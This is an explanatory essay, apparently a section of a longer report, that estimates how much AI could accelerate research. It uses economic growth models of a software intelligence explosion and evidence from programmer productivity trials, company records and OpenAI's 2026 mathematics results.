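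Computing power can also become scarce. If the faster battery team ran three times as many simulations on the same computers, the simulations would take 12 weeks instead of 4. With the original plan, the project would then take 36.6 weeks, and the speedup would fall from 1.8 to 1.4. AI researchers also run on computers, so they may compete with their simulations for the same machines.

A stage with spare capacity in one project may have none when every project speeds up. Suppose three battery teams share a laboratory that can run only one team's tests at a time. Each project needs it for 16 weeks, so three projects keep it busy for 48 weeks a year. If all three teams think ten times faster but don't change their plans, testing three projects still takes 48 weeks, and the number of projects finished per year can rise by only about 8 percent. If each team needs only two rounds of tests, or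 8 weeks, the laboratory can handle about 2.2 times as many projects as the teams used to finish. To go much beyond that, the teams would have to shorten the tests further or build another laboratory.

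## Economic models of a faster research effort

The battery team had a fixed goal and a known list of tasks. A whole field of research has neither, and when its researchers speed up, they also use up the easy discoveries sooner. Economists describe this with an idea production function, a formula that links research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of new ideas. A common version is

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

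A is the level of technology, which economists usually infer from productivity. We can set today's level to 1. S is research effort, including people, laboratories and computers, and θ is a constant.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, ten times the effort brings ten times the growth. If λ is 0.5, it brings only about 3.2 times the growth, because many researchers make the same discoveries. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find, with 0 meaning that they don't. If λ is 1 and β is 3, each 1 percent of growth takes eight times as much effort once technology has doubled.

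### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared growth with research effort in a range of industries, products and firms. For each, they divided the growth rate by the effective number of researchers. To get that number, they divided research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so that pay rises would not count as extra effort.

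Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years. Keeping it going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Growth per researcher fell by about 6.8 percent a year while density grew by about 35 percent a year, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a β of about 0.2. Each doubling therefore made the next about 15 percent harder, which compounds over 21 doublings to roughly an eighteenfold increase in the number of researchers needed.

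For the economy as a whole, β is much higher. US research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s without raising the growth rate. Growth per researcher fell by about 5.1 percent a year while technology advanced by about 1.6 percent a year, so β is about 3.

The magazine Asterisk disputes the usual interpretation of these figures. Growth per researcher could fall for other reasons, such as companies being slow to adopt good ideas. In that case β would be lower than 3, but faster research might still raise growth little until adoption improved.

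The estimate also assumes that λ is 1. If effort grows by 3 percent a year and technology by a steady 1 percent, λ = 1 and β = 3 fit the data just as well as λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5. Such data give a rough estimate of β/λ but very little information about λ itself.

### A tenfold rise in research effort

Suppose technology would grow by 1 percent a year without AI, and that λ is 1 and β is 3. Ideas then get about 3 percent harder to find each year, so research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep technology growing at 1 percent. Now suppose AI permanently raises research effort to ten times what it would otherwise have been.

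Growth jumps to 10 percent a year. But by the end of the first year, ideas are already 30 percent harder to find, and growth has dropped to 7.9 percent. Under the formula, A³ rises at a rate proportional to effort, so after t years

A³ = 1 + 10 × (e^(0.03t) − 1)

After ten years, A³ is 4.5 and A is 1.65. The first decade therefore brings about 50 years' worth of progress at the original rate, rather than 100 years' worth.

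| Years after the rise in effort | Progress so far, in years at the old pace | Lead over the world without AI, in years | Growth rate compared with the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 7.9 times |
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 3.0 times |
| 20 | 74 | 54 | 2.0 times |
| 50 | 119 | 69 | 1.25 times |
| 100 | 175 | 75 | 1.05 times |

The lead levels off near 77 years of growth at 1 percent, when technology is about 2.15 times as advanced as it would have been without AI. A³ is then ten times as large as it would have been, so ideas are ten times harder to find, which cancels the tenfold increase in research effort.

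The next table shows how much these results depend on the parameters. The last row uses the figures for computer chips.

| λ | β | Growth without AI | Progress in the first decade, in years at the old pace | Eventual lead, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1% | 50 | 77 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 1% | 39 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1% | 28 | 77 |
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 72 | 230 |
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 100 | No limit |
| 1 | 0.2 | 35% | 34 | 33 |

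In the first three rows, β/λ is 3 and the eventual lead is the same, but the results for the first decade vary a lot because they depend on λ, which nobody has measured well. A low λ is most plausible if the extra effort comes from ten times as many researchers. If the same researchers and their laboratories all worked ten times faster, they would duplicate no more work than before, and the first row would be a better guide.

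Chips have a low β, but a tenfold rise in effort gains only about 33 years, because designers improve chips so quickly that they soon run into harder problems.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, follow the economist Paul Romer in using a function with β = 0. With this function, ten times as many scientists would permanently raise the growth rate tenfold. This is hard to reconcile with the 23-fold rise in US research effort that did not raise growth. Agrawal and colleagues expect much less from AI, and would call a rise in long-term growth from 2 to 4 percent transformational.

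All these figures assume that AI multiplies the whole research effort by ten, including laboratory work. If AI speeds up only the thinking tenfold, and thinking is half the work, Amdahl's law limits the increase in total effort to a factor of about 1.8. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the first decade would then produce about 16 years' worth of progress, and the lead would level off near 20 years.

### What a century in a decade would take

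Some AI executives forecast a century of progress in a decade. In the model, a tenfold rise in research effort would achieve this if the growth rate of effort also rose tenfold. Over a normal century, effort growing at 3 percent a year increases about 20-fold. To fit that century into a decade, effort would have to start at ten times today's level and then grow by 30 percent a year. By the end of the decade it would be about 200 times today's level, compared with 13.5 times in the first example.

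If effort instead stayed at a fixed multiple of what it would otherwise have been, that multiple would have to be about 55. If effort jumped tenfold and then stopped growing, the first decade would still bring 46 years' worth of progress, but after about 120 years technology would fall behind where it would have been without AI.

Increasing human research effort 200-fold in ten years would be very hard because training scientists takes too long. AI could do it if the number or quality of AI researchers grew fast enough, and better AI technology is one possible source of that growth.

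### When better technology means more research

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, which includes training methods and data as well as program code, on a fixed number of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. S is then proportional to A, and the formula becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^λ × A^(−β) = constant × A^(λ−β)

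Let r = λ/β, the number of times technology doubles when total past research doubles. If r is greater than 1, growth speeds up as technology improves, with no further input from outside, and if r is less than 1, growth slows down. r is about 5 for chips but about 1/3 for the whole economy, so growth in the whole economy would slow even if every doubling of technology also doubled research effort.

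Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the condition with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. In one case, each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, and in the other, 1.5 times as many.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (1.5 times) | Months |
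|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

In the second case the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. That can't happen, because what software can do on a given computer must have some limit, and r has to fall as software approaches it. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Forethought argues that it is unlikely to lie just above human ability, since people are only the first animals intelligent enough to do science.

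Progress can be fast even if r is below 1. Forethought guesses that full automation would cut the doubling time of AI software from about six months to one or two, because companies could run so many AI researchers. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35 percent longer than the last, but five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, would still take less than a year. If r were 3, each doubling would take 37 percent less time than the last, and the formula would reach infinity in under three months.

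### How large is r for AI software?

Researchers can estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in human research. Forethought mostly relies on estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
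| SAT solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Forethought gives most weight to the image recognition estimate, but that estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even there r could be below 1. The last estimate is the weakest. It divides the 28 percent yearly gain that Sherry and Thompson found for the median algorithm family, on problems of size one billion, by the roughly 7 percent yearly growth in the number of US programmers and computer science graduates. Sherry and Thompson's lower figures for smaller problems would make r about 2 at size one million and slightly less than 1 at size one thousand.

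Forethought then adjusts for gains that these studies leave out. Improvements made after a model's main training might double r, and new abilities, rather than more efficient versions of old ones, might double it again. Its best guess for r is therefore between 1 and 4. However, both adjustments are judgements, and without them the estimates for fields close to modern AI are not far above 1.

### Is computing power a bottleneck?

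Computers became much more powerful in all these fields during the period studied, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may be due to the extra computing. Researchers use computing power to test their ideas. They may also have found new algorithms more easily because each new scale of computing offered problems nobody had worked on. With fixed hardware, they would lose both advantages. Forethought therefore lowers its guess for r to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves open whether progress would speed up or slow down.

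How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace computing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If thinking L and computing K are both 1 at the start and count equally, research effort is

S = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, this becomes 1/(½/K + ½/L), which is the formula for Amdahl's law with half the work speeded up. When σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of computing. (At exactly 1 the formula doesn't work, but S approaches √(K × L).)

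| σ | Research effort with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | Unlimited |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, the data implied that computing and researchers were substitutes, with σ above 1. When they allowed for the growing size of the leading AI models, the same data implied that the two were complements, with σ below 1.

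The disagreement is about what counts as a useful experiment. If better software halves the computing each experiment needs, a company can run twice as many on the same machines. In the formula, computing then grows along with thinking, so research effort doubles whatever σ is. But if researchers have to test ideas on models as large as the latest ones, which use whatever computing is available, better software doesn't let them run more experiments.

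Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. This suggests that small experiments can sometimes replace large ones, but it doesn't show that they would for every kind of new algorithm. The data cover only four companies over ten years, when staff and computing both grew rapidly, which is too little to settle the question. A company could learn more by randomly giving some teams extra researchers and others extra computing, though that would be expensive.

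Training time is another possible bottleneck, since a leading model can take months to train. Companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a better model. Forethought concludes that training time would delay an acceleration but probably not prevent one.

People can be a bottleneck too, if AI can do only some research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the maximum research capacity of a human workforce L with unlimited AI labour. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and σ, here the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, the maximum is L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)). With σ = 0.5 and 90 percent of tasks automated, research capacity can rise at most 100-fold.

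Amdahl's law would allow only a tenfold rise in this case. The difference arises because people freed from the automated tasks can move to the remaining ones, which gives each of those ten times as much labour. If the remaining tasks need rare skills, fewer people can move, and the true limit is closer to ten.

### Is AI progress already feeding itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same reasoning to current AI, which assists human researchers but does not replace them. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI makes AI improve at a faster rate while outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, stay fixed. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

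- r, the return to research
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient

They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Based on how much extra computing power has raised scores, they estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which requires roughly 15 percent more effort per point.

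Almost no data exist on how much effort rises. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI did not speed up engineers at the start of that period, and for the end they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That would mean effort doubled every 8 points, or rose by 9 percent per point, so the feedback was a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

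The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it applies to engineering work, which is only part of research. The survey also covered a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. The true feedback over the period may therefore have been even weaker.

But an average over 16 points can fail to show a recent change. If effort doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4, the average would be the same, but the feedback would now be strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing.

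The result also depends on r. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study, but a 2026 estimate that also covers later stages of training is tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled, r would be 2.1, and effort would have to rise by only about 7 percent per point. The engineers' fourfold gain would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but a twofold gain would not. But r is lower if research inputs are now growing much faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

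So AI progress is probably not feeding itself yet, but the evidence is thin. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model.

Feedback too weak to sustain itself would still raise the model's long-run growth rate. If it stayed at 0.56 of the required strength and outside inputs kept growing at the same rate, long-run growth would be about 2.3 times as fast as without feedback (1/(1 − 0.56)).

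Progress can therefore be fast below the threshold and look steady just above it, so its pace is poor evidence of whether AI has crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a quantity similar to an epidemic's reproduction number. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When this quantity is just above 1, the acceleration may be too slow to notice. In Forethought's model with r = 1.1, for example, each doubling takes only 6 percent less time than the last.

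### Why an acceleration might stop or stay narrow

The threshold can also move. If AI improves only some parts of AI development, the other parts will eventually limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that uses only 50 percent of a chip's capacity. However good AI became at writing code, it could at most double the program's speed. They therefore expect acceleration to come in spurts.

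Some new algorithms help only large models, so if computing power stops growing, AI researchers may discover excellent methods that no existing computer can use. But the extra revenue from better AI can pay for more computing and data, which adds another feedback loop. This loop is slower because companies have to build the data centres.

Even a lasting acceleration might be confined to tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and much of mathematics. Faster progress on these tasks is enough for the feedback if the same abilities produce better algorithms, but it would do much less for fields where results come slowly or are hard to judge.

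Models of the wider economy give very different results depending on whether AI speeds up the discovery of ideas. Agrawal and colleagues contrast the work of two economists. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.55 percent in total over ten years. He left out any effect on science because he considered large changes there unlikely in that time, so his estimate doesn't cover the case where research becomes much faster. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2020 study of research productivity, explored a scenario in which AI innovates by itself and the economy grows by 10 percent a year.

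Jones has since put more emphasis on bottlenecks. He calculates that even unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which accounts for about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50 percent. In a model he built with Christopher Tonetti, automation gradually speeds up growth, but the tasks that people still do improve slowly. As a result, output is only 4 percent higher after 20 years than it would otherwise have been, and 19 percent higher after 40.

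In the tenfold model, by contrast, technology is 49 percent ahead after ten years. That model multiplies all research effort at once and leaves out the slow tasks that hold back growth in Jones and Tonetti's model. Its estimate of 50 years of progress in the first decade is therefore probably too high for an AI that only makes thinking ten times faster, unless β for the whole economy is well below 3.

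## Measured speedups in software, AI research and mathematics

The growth models predict how far AI would speed up a field from how much it raises research effort, but so far the estimates of that increase have been little better than guesses. Programming and mathematics are good places to measure it. Almost all the work happens on computers or on paper, without physical experiments, so a large speedup should appear there first.

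### METR's randomised trials

The cleanest way to measure the effect of AI is to randomize when people may use it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this in a study for METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI for that task. Because programmers listed their tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't appear more productive by splitting one task into two or writing longer code.

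The programmers completed 246 jobs, averaging about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and the jobs took 19 percent longer. They had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. Outside experts in economics predicted savings of 39 percent, and those in machine learning predicted 38 percent.

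This was a hard setting for AI. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The models are also long out of date, so the measured slowdown is out of date too. The gap between what the programmers believed and what happened is still a good reason to distrust self-reported speedups.

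METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), AI reduced the time per job by 18 percent for the returning programmers and by 4 percent for the new ones. These savings correspond to speedups of 1.22 and 1.04 times, but both are statistically compatible with no effect.

METR considers the new data unreliable and the speedup estimates probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

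Suppose a programmer has one such job, plus other work that would take 60 hours without AI and 57.6 hours with it. If she submits only the other work, the trial measures a speedup of 1.04. But AI reduces her total time from 80 hours to 59.6, a speedup of 1.34. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it for a comparison.

### A company that set out to double its output

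Company records avoid this problem but bring another, because employees choose when to start using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review before it becomes part of the program.

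The average active programmer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so programmers did not raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

AI may not account for all of the increase. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each programmer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This gave their main estimate, a factor of 1.46 at the level of AI use in April 2026. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave factors of about 1.14 and 1.18, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Those methods may understate an effect that grows with practice. Output rose by only about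 12 percent when a programmer started using AI, but by one estimate it had doubled after nine months.

Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, output rose by 12 percent, which could be due to chance. The weaker result in older code fits METR's first trial, in which AI didn't help programmers working on large, mature projects.

Reviewers could not keep up with the extra code. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each one doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI systems took over much of the work, and the share they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. If the company had kept its old standard of human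 review and the old workload per reviewer, its output could have risen only 1.5-fold.

The share of changes that programmers later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This measure would not reveal slower damage, such as a program that nobody at the company fully understands. The company was an unusually favourable case, with no limit on what programmers could spend on AI. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per programmer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. He and his colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry at the time.

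### From lines of code to finished software

Pull requests are only an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the output of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, from the lines they wrote to the programs they released. The study matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier.

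The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work on their own.

| Stage | Output with AI, compared with output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
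| Releases | 1.3 times |

News reports usually quote the figure for commits, a 180 percent rise in coding activity. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the figure for releases reflects only the first two generations of tools, because agents that work on their own can't release software directly.

Some of the decline from top to bottom is harmless, since AI can write needlessly long code. But Demirer and colleagues attribute most of it to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, well below 1, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for that work.

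If we put an elasticity of 0.25 into the previous section's formula for thinking and computing, and weight the AI's output and human effort equally, doubling the AI's output raises the final output by 21 percent. Multiplying it by ten raises the final output by 26 percent, and even an unlimited amount would add almost nothing more. The real weights may differ from stage to stage, and the elasticity could rise if AI learns to do the later stages too.

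Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The middle rows of the table may be a better guide for research than the last row. A scientist who writes a program to analyse her own experiment doesn't need a polished release or customers, but she still has to check that the program is right.

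### Surveys and the AI companies' own figures

People report larger gains than these in surveys. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their work three times faster. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

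The gain in speed can differ from the gain in value because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on important analysis. With AI, in the same 40 hours, she does that analysis and also builds charts and dashboards that would have taken her another 80 hours by hand. She now does 120 hours' worth of work in 40, so she is three times as fast. But if an hour's worth of charts and dashboards is a quarter as valuable as an hour's worth of analysis, she produces only 1.5 times as much value.

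Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

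Speedups can also be estimated from records of people's work with AI. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven METR employees' work with Claude Code in January 2026. The model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. By these estimates, the employees worked roughly 1.5 to 13 times faster on these tasks with AI, but the METR researcher who ran the study thinks their true productivity gains were much smaller. Epoch AI, which used a related method on OpenAI's Codex project, gives one reason, which is that some of the code would not have been worth writing without AI, so nobody would have spent the hours that the method counts as saved.

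AI companies have mostly estimated speedups by asking their own employees. The fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's engineers apparently comes from what METR describes as a Slack poll of 130 people. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about how long their present tasks would have taken without AI, which exaggerates the gain in the same way as the dashboards do.

Anthropic also reports that an AI model achieved a 52-fold speedup on one task, making training code run faster, but says it has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development. These findings are compatible under Amdahl's law. If tasks that go 52 times faster make up a tenth of the work, the whole goes only 1.11 times faster. Even if they make up half, the whole goes 1.96 times faster, just short of a doubling. The task is also unusually well suited to AI because the model can time each new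 version of the code and see at once whether it has improved. Deciding which research ideas deserve a large experiment doesn't provide such quick feedback.

The next table puts all these figures on one scale, where 1 means no change and anything lower is a slowdown.

| Evidence | What it measures | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Speed on assigned jobs | 0.84 | Random assignment, hours logged by programmers |
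| METR's second trial | Speed on assigned jobs | 1.04 to 1.22 | The same, but with many jobs missing |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests per programmer | 1.46 (2.09 before adjustment) | Company records |
| Demirer and colleagues | Commits | 2.8 | GitHub records |
| Demirer and colleagues | Releases | 1.3 | GitHub records |
| METR's survey | Value of work | 1.4 to 2 | Self-reported |
| METR's survey | Speed of work | 3 | Self-reported |
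| METR's transcripts | Time saved on tasks done with AI | 1.5 to 13 | Estimated by an AI model |
| Anthropic's engineers | Productivity | 4 | Self-reported |
| Anthropic's training-code task | Speed of one program | 52 | Company's own test |

The multipliers are largest for single tasks and smallest for assigned jobs and finished products. A multiplier between 1.5 and 2 seems reasonable for a programmer's whole job in early 2026, and about 1.3 for released software. None of these data support a tenfold speedup of a whole job. But most of the data end by spring 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the gains were still growing, so the current multipliers are probably higher.

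### What OpenAI's mathematical results cost

Mathematics is closer to pure thinking than programming is. A proof doesn't need customers, and the proof assistant Lean can do much of the checking. Checking proofs this way was not yet routine in February 2026, when OpenAI tried one of its models on ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it was hard to tell whether such proofs were correct without expert review.

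By August the company was publishing Lean proofs alongside its results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that an early version of Astra had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. According to the announcement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the computing cost of finding all the solutions was roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) read this as the cost of each solution, and pointed out that OpenAI didn't mention how many other problems it had spent money on without success. The solutions were cheap on either reading, but nobody can calculate the average cost of a solution without knowing what OpenAI spent on the failures.

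### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September OpenAI announced a far more expensive result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and help people forecast the weather and design aircraft. Mathematicians had never settled whether the equations can break down by predicting an infinite speed, which is impossible in nature, and the question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's system produced a proof that the equations can break down, and the company says the proof has been certified in Lean, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

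Sébastien Bubeck, who led the project, said the system developed the proof over a weekend. At one point it used 10,000 AI agents, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges*. OpenAI's statements imply a computing cost of at least about $2 million, and other reports put it at $22.5 million. If all 10,000 agents had worked for 48 hours, that would be 480,000 hours of work, equivalent to 240 people working full-time for a year. So much of the system's speed came from the number of agents, whether or not each one was faster than a mathematician.

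Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent most of a year on related problems. Their progress was slow at first, then rapid from mid-August with the help of AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They announced a similar breakdown of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, the night before OpenAI's announcement. Comparing the weekend with their year would suggest a multiplier above 100, but the comparison is unreliable because the problems were related rather than identical and they also used AI.

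That comparison is unfair in both directions. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not proved the full Navier–Stokes result, but OpenAI's proof used an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed, so OpenAI did only the last part of the work that weekend.

There is also a dispute over whether the system drew on the pair's unpublished work. Buckmaster had put his drafts into OpenAI's Codex, and he says he got no answer when he asked whether the company had trained the model on them. Bubeck denied that OpenAI had used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models or direct its agents, and said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before it became public. If the model did learn from those drafts, the weekend's result relied partly on the year's work.

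### The October release

The release of 6 October is a better measure of speed, because we know roughly how often the model succeeded. Aaronson's count of about 4,000 attempts implies a success rate of about 10 percent, but the count is second-hand. He first wrote 8,000 problems and 5 percent, then corrected the figures after readers objected. He also reports that the company used its latest internal model, rather than a special system like the one for Navier–Stokes, and that the model needed an average of about three hours of computing per problem solved.

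If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the model spent about 12,000 hours in total, or 32 hours per solution, which is less than a working week. Researchers had spent years on many of these problems, so the model was many times faster than people on the ones it solved. For the other 90 percent, we know only that three hours were not enough.

Reports of the release give different totals. Aaronson mostly writes of 372 results but also mentions 376 papers, while OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, presumably because many results came with more than one. Dividing 722 by 4,000 would give a success rate of 18 percent, about twice the actual rate.

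Some of the results are also more reliable than others. Only some came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI retracted a partial result on the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, because of a sign error. Human mathematicians can make the same mistake, but when one publishes two papers a year, colleagues have more time to find it.

Estimating how much the release sped up progress requires a guess about how fast people would have solved these problems. If they would have solved 2 percent of the 4,000 each year, the 372 solutions amount to between four and five years of progress. At 5 percent a year, they amount to a little under two. Either would be a large gain for a few weeks' work, but it may not be repeatable, because the model has now solved the problems that were easiest for it. The next batch will need a better model or more computing.

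Smaller examples suggest that models available to the public speed up mathematics too. In 2016 Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed that the standard axioms of set theory can't determine the 8,000th Busy Beaver number. (The nth Busy Beaver number is the longest time that an n-state program for a simple kind of computer can run before it stops.) By early October 2026, others had lowered 8,000 to 393. Jeffrey Ketchersid then used Claude agents to reach 335, and further AI-assisted work brought it down to 230 by 19 October. At the previous decade's average percentage rate of decline, going from 393 to 230 would have taken nearly two years. The problem also got much more attention than usual that month, so AI doesn't account for all of the speedup.

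### How long people need to understand the proofs

One of the August results concerns a question that Henry Yuen, a quantum computing theorist, left open in 2016. He had proved that when players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning them all shrinks towards zero, but he didn't establish whether it shrinks exponentially. A month before the release, he tried GPT-5.5 on this question without much progress, and then OpenAI's newer model answered it.

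In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) guesses that he might need an afternoon to check the proof's calculations. He would need much longer to understand why anyone would try this approach and what else it could prove. The manuscript covers routine material at length but introduces its main idea without explanation, and asking ChatGPT questions for an hour helped him little. He presumes that the proof is correct because there is a Lean version, but says this gives him no understanding.

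The Unique Games proof took longer to understand. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent essentially all her time on the proof for several weeks before her first talks, and found the manuscript impossible to read without AI. If she worked 40 hours a week for three weeks, she needed 120 hours to understand what the model had found in an average of three hours. This estimate excludes the time of the colleagues who studied the proof with her.

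If each of the 372 results took one specialist three weeks, the total would be about 21 years of work. That is not much for the whole profession, but only a few people have the background for any given result, and they have other work to do.

How much AI speeds up mathematics depends on how long a problem would have taken without it. Suppose an AI finds a proof overnight and a mathematician needs three weeks to understand it. If she would have needed two years to find a proof herself, the work goes about 35 times faster, but if she would have needed six weeks, it goes only twice as fast. A faster AI wouldn't help, because she would still need three weeks to understand the proof.

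Some mathematicians doubt that the number of solved problems measures progress. Terence Tao, whom Kahn quotes, argues that the reasons for trying an approach often matter more than the answer, as do failed attempts, which AI companies rarely publish. Mathematicians use both to develop methods for other problems. If Tao is right, a release of answers without explanations is worth less than the same number of human papers, and the estimate of two to five years' progress is too high.

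The opposing view is that people may not need to understand the proofs, because AI models could build on one another's results. Aaronson mentions this possibility but hopes human understanding will remain central to mathematics. If it doesn't, the time specialists need to understand proofs would no longer limit how fast new theorems appear, and mathematics could speed up far more than tenfold. People would then have to rely on formal checks for theorems they don't understand, and on AI models to identify the useful ones.

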